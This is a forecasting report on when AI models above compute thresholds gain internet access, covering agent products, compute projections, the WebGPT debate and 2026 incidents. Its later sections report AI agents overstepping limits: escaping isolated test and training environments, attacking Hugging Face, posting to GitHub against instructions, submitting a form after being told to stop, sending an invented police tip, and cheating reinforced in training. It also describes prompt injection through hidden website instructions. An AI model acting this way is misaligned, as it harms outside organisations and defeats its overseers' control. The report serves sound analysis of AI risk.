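The condition in the bottom row is very likely to hold. The chance that Grok 3 exceeded ten times GPT-4's compute is about 80%, and the chance for GPT-4.5 is about 60%. If these estimates were independent, the chance that at least one model passed would be 1 − (0.2 × 0.4), or 92%. They aren't fully independent, because both depend on the estimate for GPT-4. If OpenAI used far more compute for GPT-4 than Epoch thinks, both models could fall short. Grok 4 adds little, since Epoch scaled its estimate up from Grok 3's. A reasonable estimate is just under 90% that the condition is actually met, and about 95% that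 a council would rule that it is, because a council would probably accept Epoch's published figures.

The council would still have several decisions to make:

- It would have to choose a date, with little in the question to guide it.
- It would have to decide whether an estimate with no confirmation from xAI is good enough. If it insisted on a figure from the developer, it could hardly ever answer item 3 for a closed model.
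- It would have to decide whether DeepSearch gave Grok 3 live access. If it thought not, GPT-4.5 or Grok 4 could still meet the strict reading before the end of 2025.
- It might have to consider xAI's statement that Grok 3 was "still in training" at launch. This shouldn't matter much, because pretraining was already complete and had used most of the compute.

If the council accepts any of the three models, the "1 OOM by 2030" and "1 OOM by 2040" questions both resolve yes, whichever date it chooses.

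### From searching to acting

The three large models mostly read the web. As far as anyone can tell, the models that began taking actions on it in 2025 were smaller.

OpenAI released Operator as a research preview on 23 January 2025. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), its model combined GPT-4o's ability to interpret images with reasoning learned through reinforcement learning. Operator viewed screenshots of a browser window and used the buttons, menus and text fields as a person would. Typical tasks were ordering groceries, booking a table and buying event tickets. The browser ran remotely, so customers did not have to provide a computer for Operator to control, as they did with Anthropic's computer use.

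OpenAI's system card named three risks: a user might ask for something harmful, the model might make a mistake, or a website might contain hidden instructions that take over the model. On 23 May, OpenAI replaced the GPT-4o-based version of Operator with one based on its reasoning model o3 and said it was keeping the same layers of protection (OpenAI, 2025). The table shows how OpenAI matched safeguards to risks.

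| Risk | Main safeguards in the o3 version |
|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Safety training, limits on how fast anyone can use the service |
| The model's own mistakes | Confirmation before transactions, refusal of the riskiest tasks, supervision by the user on sensitive sites |
| Hidden instructions on websites | Training against such attacks, a monitor that checks each screenshot and pauses the task, confirmation of final actions |

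Supervision meant "watch mode", which required the user to monitor the model while it worked on sites such as email. Most of these measures depend on a person or another model detecting a problem in time. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that many of its protections relied on machine learning and that resistance to deliberate attacks was "still an open research problem". It still released Operator, expecting attackers to find new methods.

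The system card also included a rule that OpenAI could deploy a model only if its risk rating, after safeguards, was medium or lower. OpenAI rated Operator's model low for cybersecurity, for autonomy and for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and medium for persuasion. These categories describe dangerous abilities, and none of them covers web access. The rule therefore allowed a weak enough model to have almost any connection, provided that OpenAI thought its safeguards worked.

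On 17 July, OpenAI combined Operator with deep research in ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) lists four parts: long research tasks, a visual browser, a terminal for running code, and connections to a user's other accounts, such as Google Drive. The terminal had "limited network access", whereas ChatGPT's code interpreter had no internet access when OpenAI introduced it a little over two years earlier, in 2023.

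Giving one model a browser, access to private files and the ability to run programs increased the damage that hidden instructions on a single web page could do. The system card describes further safeguards for this reason.

None of this adds a clear case at 1 OOM. Epoch estimated that training GPT-4o took between 1 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and that OpenAI's later training for products such as Operator used at most as much again. The combined total is therefore at most 10^26 FLOP, half of what item 3 requires. The size of the model in ChatGPT agent is unknown, although OpenAI placed it in the same family as o3. The 2025 question would therefore be much harder to resolve for a judge who required a model to click and type on websites, which is a stricter requirement than either reading here.

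### AI browsers and coding agents

Perplexity, a search company, released its Comet browser at about the time xAI launched Grok 4, as TechTarget noted. OpenAI followed later that year with Atlas. These products moved the model from a remote browser into the one people use to shop, read email and log in to their banks.

These agents differ widely in how closely a person can supervise them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) grades agents on a five-level scale, from the user directing the work (level 1) to the user only observing it (level 5). ChatGPT agent ranges from 2 to 4 and asks for approval before steps such as checkout. Comet ranges from 4 to 5, and after giving it a task, the user can do little until it finishes.

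Security researchers found several weaknesses in the Comet browser in 2025. Some could make it treat text on a malicious page as a command, and others could let a specially written web address extract data from connected services. Staufer and colleagues found no published safety evaluation of Comet as an agent and no third-party testing.

Websites also have trouble telling who is visiting. ChatGPT agent signs each request cryptographically, so a site can check that it came from OpenAI's product. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues studied, it was the only one that did this, and six identified themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers. Perplexity argued that an assistant fetching a page for its user is like a human assistant and needn't obey robots.txt. Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's Comet browser didn't identify itself as an agent.

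Perplexity's browser, Comet, doesn't help to resolve item 3. Almost every agent in the index runs on a GPT, Claude or Gemini model unless its developer is a frontier lab or a Chinese company, so Comet probably runs on another company's model. The test is who wrote the software, and Perplexity wrote the browser, so the connection counts as a customer's choice. OpenAI's browser, Atlas, counts as a deliberate connection because OpenAI also made the model, but the model's size is unknown.

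Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI are another route to the internet. They edit files and run commands on the user's machine through a terminal. An agent with an unrestricted terminal has the highest level of access even if it never opens a browser, though these programs usually ask the user before running a sensitive command. As with Codex, an open network connection through them would count as the developer's own.

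Of the models known to act on the internet in 2025, those that Anthropic's customers could run in Claude Code probably came closest to the 1-OOM line. Epoch speculatively estimates that one of them, Claude Opus 4, used 7.5 times GPT-4's compute.

### Counting agents with web access

A survey of all large models that noted which ones had internet access would give a forecaster a proper base rate, but no survey here does this. The nearest are two editions of the AI Agent Index, a public database of agents. The first, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), recorded each system's components (including its tools), uses and safety practices. The second, by Staufer and colleagues, covered fewer systems in more detail, with a cutoff of 31 December 2025.

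The paper covers 30 agents, chosen from 95 candidates. To be included, an agent had to handle complex goals with limited supervision, be available to the public, and either matter commercially or attract a lot of interest. Seven of the paper's contributors filled in 45 fields for each agent, using public documents and the companies' replies. They didn't run experiments on the agents. The companies had four weeks to correct the entries, and they commented substantively on only four of the 30.

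| Finding | Number of the 30 agents |
|---|---|
| Advertise operating a browser or other graphical interface | 7 |
| Advertise research or gathering information | 12 |
| Support a common standard for attaching tools | 20 |
| Make no clear statement about how they access the web or treat sites' rules | 16 |
| Document running in an isolated environment | 9 |
| Publish no internal safety results | 25 |

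The paper doesn't give a total for agents with web access, and adding the rows above would count some agents more than once. At least seven advertise operating a browser or graphical interface. The 14 agents with some clear statement about web conduct are a more plausible minimum for access of any kind. The true number could be close to 30, because business platforms often reach the web through a search service or another company's software, which may not appear in their documents.

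Even an exact count would overstate how common access is among AI models. The index included only agents that could change things through a computer and choose their own tools, so a model that a lab kept offline could never have qualified. The index is therefore good evidence about what products with tools look like, but it provides almost no evidence about how many models labs hold back.

Only four products had a system card specific to the agent: ChatGPT agent, Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. By comparison, AI Agent Index's *Further Details* counts 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy. OpenAI's openness about the risks of Operator was therefore unusual. A forecaster who read only system cards would get too favourable a picture of how companies connect models to the web.

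*How are AI Agents used?*, a larger study from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), counted tools instead of agents. It covers 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026. All of them used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets any compatible model use a tool. Twenty of the agents in the index also support MCP.

Tools that take actions, such as running code or operating a browser, grew from 24% of monthly downloads at the start of the period to 65% sixteen months later. General-purpose tools for open settings, including the open web, rose from 41% to 50%. The number of MCP servers able to make payments grew from 46 in January 2025 to more than 1,200 a year later. Many of these servers are for cryptocurrency, where a mistaken transfer may be impossible to reverse.

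AISI counted downloads rather than use, and 90% of them were for software development and other IT work. Customers also attach most of these tools themselves. The figures therefore add no cases to item 3, but they show that a developer selling a model through an API in 2026 could expect customers to give it ways of acting online, even if the developer built none.

### The leading developers by the end of 2025

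OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 in ChatGPT, which could already search the web. Epoch AI says GPT-5's training run was relatively small because OpenAI concentrated on post-training. Epoch roughly estimates that the new post-training methods could match a model's earlier performance with a tenth of the pretraining. GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks and reached far more people, but it may be too small to count as a case in this section.

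Anthropic added web search to Claude in March 2025, so the product was already connected to the internet when Claude Opus 4 came out in May. The scale of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is even harder to determine. Epoch AI thinks Google probably used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it, based on the company's resources and the model's performance, but gives no more precise estimate. Google also had a computer-use agent and a coding agent by the end of the year.

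Meta had no known candidate. It had run an internet-connected assistant since 2023, but Epoch estimated the training compute of Meta's largest announced model, Llama 4 Behemoth, at 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, or 2.6 times GPT-4's. Epoch made this preliminary estimate while the model was still in training.

Chinese companies were also connecting models to the internet. Their products in the index include ByteDance's Agent TARS and Alibaba's MobileAgent, which operate computers or phones. But the largest Chinese model in Epoch's mid-2025 list, GLM-4-Plus, was trained with an estimated 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, less than twice GPT-4's compute. So the known models above the line through 2025 came from the United States, probably from only two companies.

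The main missing information about the flagship models of 2026 is their size. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Grok 4.6 and Meta's Muse Spark have no established training compute. They probably had internet access at launch, since the products around such models had search before 2026, but that history doesn't prove it. Anyone adding a 2026 model to the record should check the developer's launch page for the date, the level of access and who could use it.

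For this reason, the table below stops at the end of 2025, and a later model's absence from it doesn't mean the model was offline. "Size known" means that Epoch has published an estimate based on training details, even if the developer hasn't confirmed it.

| Model and product | Model released | Connected | Level of access | Developer's reason | Main safeguards | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
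| GPT-4o derivative in Operator | 23 January 2025 | Same day | Acting on live sites | Everyday tasks in a browser | Confirmations, watch mode, monitor for hidden instructions | Size unknown, probably below 1 OOM |
| Grok 3 in DeepSearch | February 2025 | Same day | Web and X, probably live pages | Missing context, recent news | None specific to web access announced | Size known, about 23 times GPT-4 |
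| GPT-4.5 in ChatGPT | 27 February 2025 | Same day | Search index and live pages | Up-to-date information | Safety tests before release, Pro subscribers first | Size unknown, close to 1 OOM |
| Claude Opus 4 in Claude | May 2025 | Through Claude's existing search | Web search | Current information | Citations | Size unknown, probably just below 1 OOM |
| o3 in Operator | April 2025 | 23 May 2025 in this product | Acting on live sites | Replacing the GPT-4o version | Same approach as the first Operator | Size unknown |
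| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Same day | Live web browsing, search of X | Recent information, difficult research | None specific to web access announced | Size known, about 25 times GPT-4 |
| o3-family model in ChatGPT agent | 17 July 2025 | Same day | Acting on live sites, code with limited network access | Research and action in one tool | Approval for sensitive steps, limited network, signed requests | Size unknown |
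| GPT-5 in ChatGPT | August 2025 | Through ChatGPT's existing search | Search index and live pages | Current information | Links to sources | Size unknown, probably below GPT-4.5 |
| OpenAI model in ChatGPT Atlas | 2025 | With the browser's agent mode | Acting on live sites, including logged-in accounts | Tasks in the user's own browser | Training and testing against hidden instructions | Size unknown |

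## Internet access before release: training, testing and internal use

A developer usually has a model for months before the public launch and may connect it to the internet during that time. A model that will browse for customers has to be trained to browse, testers want to see how it behaves on real websites, and employees often use it before the public does. For example, an outside tester connected GPT-4 to a search tool months before its release.

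Internet connections made before release don't count under the strict reading, which requires a release. Under the loose reading, a model connected during this period can meet a deadline even if it launches just after it, and models that never launch can also be included.

### The dispute over WebGPT

OpenAI announced in December 2021 that it had trained WebGPT on the live web, and people have argued about the practice since. OpenAI thought the added risk was small with GPT-3, but expected it to grow as models became more capable and said it was working on internal safeguards.

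The most persistent critic, writing on a forum for AI safety researchers, agreed that connecting GPT-3 wasn't risky. He objected to the method, which he saw as reinforcement learning on the internet and about the worst direction for the field to take. Such training rewards a model for acting on its own initiative where its actions can have permanent effects and are hard to supervise. He also expected other developers to copy OpenAI with stronger models. He thought that if OpenAI wanted to find risky behaviour early, it should use strong safeguards and make clear that this kind of research had to stop soon.

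Another critic considered it a basic rule never to give an AI internet access. A reader replied that the rule can't apply to every program, so there has to be a line somewhere, and OpenAI had at least said which side of it WebGPT was on. But the same reader raised a harder problem for OpenAI, which remains even if OpenAI was right about WebGPT. If each lab judges the danger of its own research, the most dangerous research will tend to go to whichever lab underestimates the danger most.

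A member of the WebGPT team had already answered some of this. He argued that more capable models need less access to do harm, so only severe restrictions would make them much safer, and those would hinder research. Working with weak models would reveal problems while the stakes were low and teach labs how to monitor models. He did suggest that labs think hard before training models on tasks that require changing something in the real world.

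A second defender, whom the team had consulted beforehand, thought that a weaker model with more access was better than a smarter one with less. He argued that a model smart enough to do serious damage through a browser could probably do it some other way, and that labs would give their models much more powerful access internally. If a successor to WebGPT cheated in training, he thought the value of the lesson would outweigh the harm. But he would have thought differently if WebGPT had accounted for more than a thousandth of the risk from OpenAI's work.

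The first critic was unconvinced and replied that if even slight access lets a capable model do great harm, labs should restrict access more, and the burden of doing so is no excuse. Someone later described a compromise in which a lab trains a model offline and connects it only when it is ready for use.

### How the arguments have held up

OpenAI seems to have been right about WebGPT itself, since nobody has reported harm from it. It was also right that the risk would grow, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that the company's safeguards didn't keep up. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test reached systems they weren't authorised to access, both inside the company and at Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and datasets. The main model involved was an internal one that OpenAI never meant to release.

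The critics' point about rewards has held up fairly well. OpenAI found that complex forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to this model, and that training had reinforced them. But the critics expected trouble to come from labs giving models access to the live web, and OpenAI had meant to keep these agents offline. This fits the second defender's view that a capable enough model will find another way.

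The claim that WebGPT set a precedent for research with internet access is hard to test. OpenAI later did such research, but customer demand for agents that could browse would have been reason enough without WebGPT. Facebook had also published a chatbot with search several months before WebGPT.

The defenders were partly right about early practice. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. When staff began limited, monitored use of the model, it failed in ways OpenAI's tests had missed. OpenAI turned these failures into new tests and found that improving the model's results on them also improved its behaviour in real use. But practice only helps if somebody acts on what it reveals. In late May 2026, one of OpenAI's teams noticed agents getting unauthorised internet access, but the people who handled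 a related security problem in early July still didn't know how significant this was.

Evidence is mixed on how burdensome it would be to keep models offline during training. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer said in September 2026 that training draws on many tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers build and change the environments. By his count, nearly every post he wrote drew five to ten comments telling him to simply disconnect the models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had told Fortune that separating AI data centres from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or wherever else they were. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) includes both accounts. Adler also doubted that the safety benefit would justify the burden if only one company did this.

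Yet in October OpenAI announced that it would train its most advanced models offline. It now considers the live internet unnecessary for training and "most evaluation", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. This doesn't quite contradict Adler, who was talking about disconnecting whole data centres. OpenAI disconnected the environments its agents work in, and after July it kept some links for metrics, logging and authentication, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

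The defenders' claim that useful restrictions would be too expensive therefore looks weaker than it did in 2021. It could still be right, because OpenAI first had to build a large substitute for the web, and nobody outside the company can check whether training on it produces worse models.

OpenAI's policy is close to a middle course on internet access. *Securing our frontier model training environment* distinguishes research settings from those in which customers use OpenAI's released models. The offline rule applies to models in development, which may not have finished their safety training. It does not commit OpenAI to keeping finished models off the internet.

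### What developers disclose about training

No leading developer seems to have published a full account of where it trains its agents to browse. The best evidence about OpenAI comes from its descriptions of what it later restricted.

In its August report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI wrote that it disabled internet access "for some tasks" and had not enabled it for "many" of the environments in the May and June training runs. Both phrases suggest that other tasks had access. A week earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described halting research runs that could execute code or use tools able to reach the internet. In a statement on 23 October, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had "removed live internet access for all frontier models during training".

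The last of these statements is the strongest evidence, because a company can only remove access that some of its models had. Together, the statements make it very likely that OpenAI deliberately trained at least one of its leading models with live internet access before the change. They don't show which models had access, whether those models could only read pages or also act on websites, or when the practice began.

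OpenAI's agents now train on what it calls an "offline world", a large indexed collection of saved web pages. The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access* reports that OpenAI also uses simulated internet environments. Saved pages are enough for learning to search and read, but a model learning to order groceries needs a site that responds when it fills in a form. A simulated site lets it practice repeatedly without placing real orders.

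The loose reading counts access to a search engine's stored copy of the web as an internet connection. Applied literally, it would also count the offline world, which OpenAI chose in order to keep its models off the internet. The sensible ruling is that a saved collection inside a sealed training environment isn't a connection, because the model's queries are not supposed to leave that environment. A commercial search tool is different because it keeps up with the web and passes the model's queries to whoever runs it.

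OpenAI might not keep training offline for long. It plans to do so until its safeguards improve enough to "justify broader internet access", as quoted by Engadget, and it hasn't explained how much improvement that would take.

Anthropic has disclosed more about testing than about training, and the disclosures described here don't establish whether Claude trained on live websites. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that most of its cybersecurity test environments have no internet connection, and calls for a wider discussion of how to weigh the realism that internet access adds to pre-release tests against the risks. In October, Anthropic restricted live access across its internal evaluations and took some public ones offline or stopped running them, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations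 after Claude bypasses safeguards*. It is also reviewing its training environments and removing or fixing those that reward a model for getting around limits on its tools.

The other developers have disclosed even less. xAI doesn't appear to have said whether Grok 4 learned to browse using live, recorded or simulated pages. This gap matters because Grok 4 is one of the few models with a published compute estimate more than ten times GPT-4's. If it trained on live pages, it was first connected to the internet before its launch in July 2025. Google and Meta, which also make products that use the web, seem to have published no comparable account of training.

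### Sorting the 2026 events

The 2026 incidents received far more attention than any product launch with web search, but most of them don't count toward item 3 because the developer was trying to keep the model offline.

During an internal test, OpenAI asked a long-horizon model to improve a public benchmark for training small language models and to post its results only to Slack, the workplace messaging service. The benchmark's instructions asked for results on GitHub, so the model got past restrictions on outside access and posted them there too. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in a series of record-breaking entries. OpenAI had not intended the model to connect to GitHub.

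Permission to use Slack is a less clear case of internet access. Slack is an outside service, and OpenAI evidently wanted the model's messages to reach it. But messaging colleagues is much more limited than having access to the web, and a judge shouldn't rule yes on that permission alone.

One of the later entries in the same episode came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect had intentionally connected to the internet while testing it on the same benchmark. Claude found the OpenAI model's post, built on it and credited it. Because an outside company arranged the test, the connection counts only if Anthropic knew about it in advance and agreed.

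**The attack on Hugging Face.** OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while taking a cybersecurity test in environments that the company had designed to isolate them. The company had not deliberately connected the main model, or the GPT-5.6 Sol agents that also took part, to the internet. Agents had first reached the internet without authorisation on 26 May, while the company was still training new research models.

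This incident is best classed as an accident that OpenAI handled badly. The one serious argument for counting it is that a route staff knowingly leave open is deliberate, and an OpenAI team did see unauthorised access in late May. But noticing the access isn't the same as deciding to allow it, and by OpenAI's account the warning never reached the people who could have made that decision. An internal message from June approving the access would change this classification.

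**Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations.** After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had reached outside organisations' real systems without authorisation. The six runs made up three incidents, each with a different model. Anthropic had told Claude in the instructions that it had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that provided the test environments. By September, Anthropic had found a fourth incident after searching 481 million transcripts. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four incidents came from the same partner's tests.

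Anthropic believed Claude was offline, but the test environment's internet connection was already open, so Claude didn't have to break out. This is the clearest example of a test environment left online by mistake.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude took actions it shouldn't have on live websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. These cases fit the loose reading best and had the mildest consequences. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an online form after Anthropic had told it to stop just before that step. In another, a model sent the police a tip containing invented information, but the tip went to spam, so they never received it.

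Anthropic gave Claude internet access deliberately, though it didn't intend the actions Claude took. It had provided a tool for fetching web pages, and an instruction to stop before the last step of an online form only makes sense if the model is expected to be on the website. It is unclear how many of these runs took place before the model involved was released. Only those runs count as early connections, since the others just confirm that a model already on sale could use the web.

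**Tests by a government evaluator.** When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) turns on internet access in a test, the connection counts under the loose reading only if the developer agreed to it. The judge would also need to know whether the test used the real internet, because a simulated one may look real to the model but doesn't connect it to anything outside the test.

On 20 September, a model that OpenAI was training in an offline environment got onto the internet and reached another company's chatbot, according to Business Standard. OpenAI had built the environment to prevent internet access, so the connection was an accident. The company had already upgraded its security after the Hugging Face attack (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). A developer's decision to train a model offline is therefore good evidence of its intent but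 weaker evidence that the model stayed offline.

| Event | What the model reached | Who made the connection | Did the developer intend it? | Stage | Loose reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-horizon model on GitHub | A live public website | The model | No | Internal test | No |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Systems at OpenAI and other organisations | The agents | No | Testing, after earlier access in training | No |
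| Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations | Outside organisations' systems | Anthropic and its partner, by mistake | No | Testing | No |
| Claude's actions on real websites | Live websites | Anthropic | Yes, though not the actions | Testing and internal use | Yes |
| AISI test with the internet on | Live internet, unless simulated | AISI | Only if the developer agreed | Testing | Depends on both |
| September incident | Another company's chatbot | The model | No | Training | No |
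| OpenAI's training with live access, before it removed it | The live web, to an unknown extent | OpenAI | Yes | Training | Yes |

None of these cases counts under the strict reading, because none of the connections was part of a release. Neither of the two clear yeses in the last column is a confirmed case for item 3, because training compute hasn't been established for any of the models. OpenAI described the main model in the Hugging Face attack as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but this doesn't establish its training compute unless the size of GPT-5.6 Sol is known.

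### Counting the cases nobody has disclosed

Accidents are evidently hard to find even from inside a company. OpenAI's agents first gained unauthorised access on 26 May, and the company took 55 days from then to connect their activity with the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April, but the company didn't find it until late July, when another lab's disclosure prompted it to look. The two organisations that Anthropic could reach hadn't noticed anything either. The lack of similar reports from before 2026 is therefore only weak evidence that such accidents weren't happening.

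Accidents that do no damage rarely become news. When Anthropic searched recent tests of unreleased models, it found several other errors in its isolation that models had used, none of which had led to a breach outside. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentions them briefly. Undiscovered accidents, however many there are, do not affect a count of deliberate connections.

Undisclosed *deliberate* connections do matter under the loose reading, and the 2026 events suggest there were quite a few. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic announced that it was putting unreleased models on the live web. OpenAI's practice became known when it explained what it was switching off, and Anthropic's when some of its tests went wrong. A developer whose tests went smoothly would have had no reason to mention them, so the public record is biased towards labs that had problems and chose to report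 them.

This affects the total less than it might seem to, because item 3 counts models, and a model needs only one connection to count. If a lab trains a model on live websites and later releases it with web search, the model would have counted anyway, and the early access changes only the date. Secret connections add to the total only when the lab never releases the model or releases it without web access. For illustration, if labs released 20 sufficiently large models with web access and kept another six internal, three of which they deliberately connected, the public count would be 20 and the true count 23. The public record would then omit about 13% of the cases.

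The change of date can still alter the result in a cell of the grid. A model that finishes training in autumn 2030 and launches the following February misses an end-of-2030 deadline under the strict reading. Under the loose reading, it meets the deadline if its developer connected it to the internet for testing in November, but a resolution council could count that test only if the developer disclosed it. When models launch a few months after training, the choice of reading affects only those from the last part of the period.

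The new restrictions make this head start less likely. If OpenAI keeps training offline and Anthropic keeps its tests offline, the first deliberate connection will often come at or shortly before launch. Internal use is the most likely exception, because OpenAI's October announcement covers training and evaluation, and the company doesn't appear to have announced the same rule for employees who use a finished model for their work.

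## How many models will pass each size, and when

A forecast of whether models above a given size will be connected to the internet by 2030 or 2040 has to start with when the first one will be trained, since none can be connected before then. The number of such models matters too, because one developer might keep a very large model offline, but dozens of developers are unlikely to all do so.

### Epoch's projection

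The most detailed public projection is Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), published in May of that year. It has six inputs, and three of them give the size of the largest training run in a future year:

largest run = cost of the chip cluster × operations per second that a dollar buys × length of the run in seconds

Epoch's figures for early 2025 show how this works. The leading cluster cost about $3 billion. In 2023, an H100 chip with its share of servers and networking cost between $24,000 and $48,000, so take $36,000, and assume that the chip achieves 4 × 10^14 operations per second, or 40% of its 16-bit peak. A dollar then bought about 1.1 × 10^10 operations per second. Epoch expects this figure to improve 1.3-fold each year, which makes it about 1.6 × 10^10 by the start of 2025. For a run of 100 days, the arithmetic is:

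(3 × 10^9 dollars) × (1.6 × 10^10) × (8.64 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 4 × 10^26 FLOP

This is close to Epoch's estimate of 4.6 × 10^26 for Grok 3, which came out that February.

Epoch uses the other three inputs to get from the largest run to a count of models. It starts with the spread of models from 2010 to 2024 below the largest run of their time, with a few near the top and a long tail of smaller ones. It adjusts this spread to fit a forecast of how many models will have more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. It then forecasts how many notable models developers will release each year, draws that many model sizes at random from the adjusted spread, and counts those above a given threshold. "Notable" models are those that advance the state of the art, attract many citations or users, cost a lot to train or have historical importance.

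| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models near the largest run in 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |
| First model above 10^28 FLOP | 2029 | 2028 | 2027 |

In the conservative scenario, companies finish the clusters they were building in 2025 and then stop spending more, perhaps because AI disappoints them. In the aggressive scenario, investors become convinced that AI will soon automate much of the economy. The median total number of models above 10^26 FLOP rises from 10 at the start of 2026 to about 30 a year later, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. More than 100 of those 235 are also above 10^27 FLOP.

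Epoch's thresholds are half the size of the two lower thresholds in item 3, so its counts need to be scaled down to match. In the median scenario, raising the threshold tenfold cuts the count from 235 models to a little over 100. If each doubling of the threshold cuts the count by the same proportion, that proportion is about a quarter. That gives roughly 180 models above the 1-OOM line by 2030 and about 75 above the 2-OOM line. The second number is probably a bit high, because counts fall faster near the size of the largest training run.

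#### How far to trust the counts

Epoch tested the method by fitting it to data up to 2022 and predicting how many models would pass each of four high thresholds in 2024. The predictions were off by 5 models on average, or by 8.5 when the data stopped at 2019, before GPT-3. In these tests, Epoch extended the past trend in training compute instead of deriving future compute from investment. The tests therefore support Epoch's way of estimating the number of models from the size of the largest training run, but they don't show whether anyone will pay for a $200 billion cluster.

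The counts are of base models. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 count as one because DeepSeek trained R1 from V3, and a lab that sells five versions of one large model adds one to the total. This does not affect a yes-or-no answer to item 3, but it means the counts do not forecast how many connected products there will be.

Epoch also warns that it may miss three-quarters of the models trained with 100 to 1,000 times less compute than the largest, since small models are seldom notable. By 2030 a model trained with 10^26 FLOP could be that far below the largest, so the true number of models above 10^26 FLOP may be well over 235.

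Epoch AI's projection leaves out regulation, which is the most important omission for item 3, as well as wars and natural disasters. It is therefore a forecast of what companies would build if no government stopped them. Kumar and Manning made a separate forecast of model counts to 2028 at about the same time, but they also used Epoch's database of notable models, so agreement between the two forecasts is weaker support than it looks.

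### When the largest run reaches 2 and 5 OOMs

Grok 4, with an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP in July 2025, is the natural place to start. The 2-OOM line is 4 times higher and the 5-OOM line 4,000 times higher. If the largest run grows by a factor of g each year, the wait in years is:

ln(4) / ln(g) for 2 OOMs, and ln(4,000) / ln(g) for 5 OOMs

Epoch AI's median scenario uses growth of 4.6 times a year. In a September 2026 summary, Epoch put growth since 2020 at about 5 times a year, with a 90% range from 4 to 6.

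| Growth each year | 2 OOMs (2 × 10^27) | 5 OOMs (2 × 10^30) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 times | April 2026 | February 2030 |
| 4.6 times | June 2026 | December 2030 |
| 4 times | July 2026 | July 2031 |
| 3 times | October 2026 | Early 2033 |
| 2 times | July 2027 | Mid-2037 |
| 1.4 times | August 2029 | 2050 |

The 2-OOM date hardly depends on the growth rate, since even 1.3-fold annual growth would reach 2 OOMs by the end of 2030. Reaching 5 OOMs by the end of 2040 requires average growth of at least 1.7-fold a year for fifteen years. That is far below the recent trend but would still be remarkable for something that already costs billions.

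Growth of 4.6 times a year would reach the line at five orders of magnitude only weeks before the end of 2030, and I would be cautious about that rate anyway.

 

For training compute to grow 4.6-fold a year until 2030, spending on the largest cluster would have to grow about 3.1-fold a year, from $3 billion at the start of 2025 to around $900 billion at the start of 2030. This is because Epoch AI's inputs have price-performance improving only 1.3-fold a year and runs getting only about 13% longer each year. That spending is close to the aggressive scenario. The median scenario has a $200 billion cluster, which Epoch cut from about $300 billion because the total power demand looked too high. By the same arithmetic as before, with a run of about 184 days, $200 billion buys around 2 × 10^29 FLOP at the start of 2030, which is 4 OOMs above GPT-4. A faster move to low-precision arithmetic could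 close some of the gap between the median scenario and 4.6-fold annual growth, but a forecaster shouldn't treat the two as the same.

### What labs have trained since Grok 4

On the 4.6-fold trend, the largest training run should have reached about 3 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026. Epoch still listed Grok 4's run as the largest known that month. Either growth had stalled for more than a year, or developers had trained larger models without publishing enough to estimate their compute.

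The best evidence is about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called it the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. The article describes these as server racks, but a rack of this kind holds 72 chips, and Brockman's count was of chips. They were Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which can do about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, according to *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on a forum for AI safety researchers. The length of the run is less certain. *GPT-6*, an unofficial page about the model, has training starting around January 2026 and pretraining ending around July. Six months at 40% utilisation would give:

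100,000 × (2.5 × 10^15) × 0.4 × (1.56 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP

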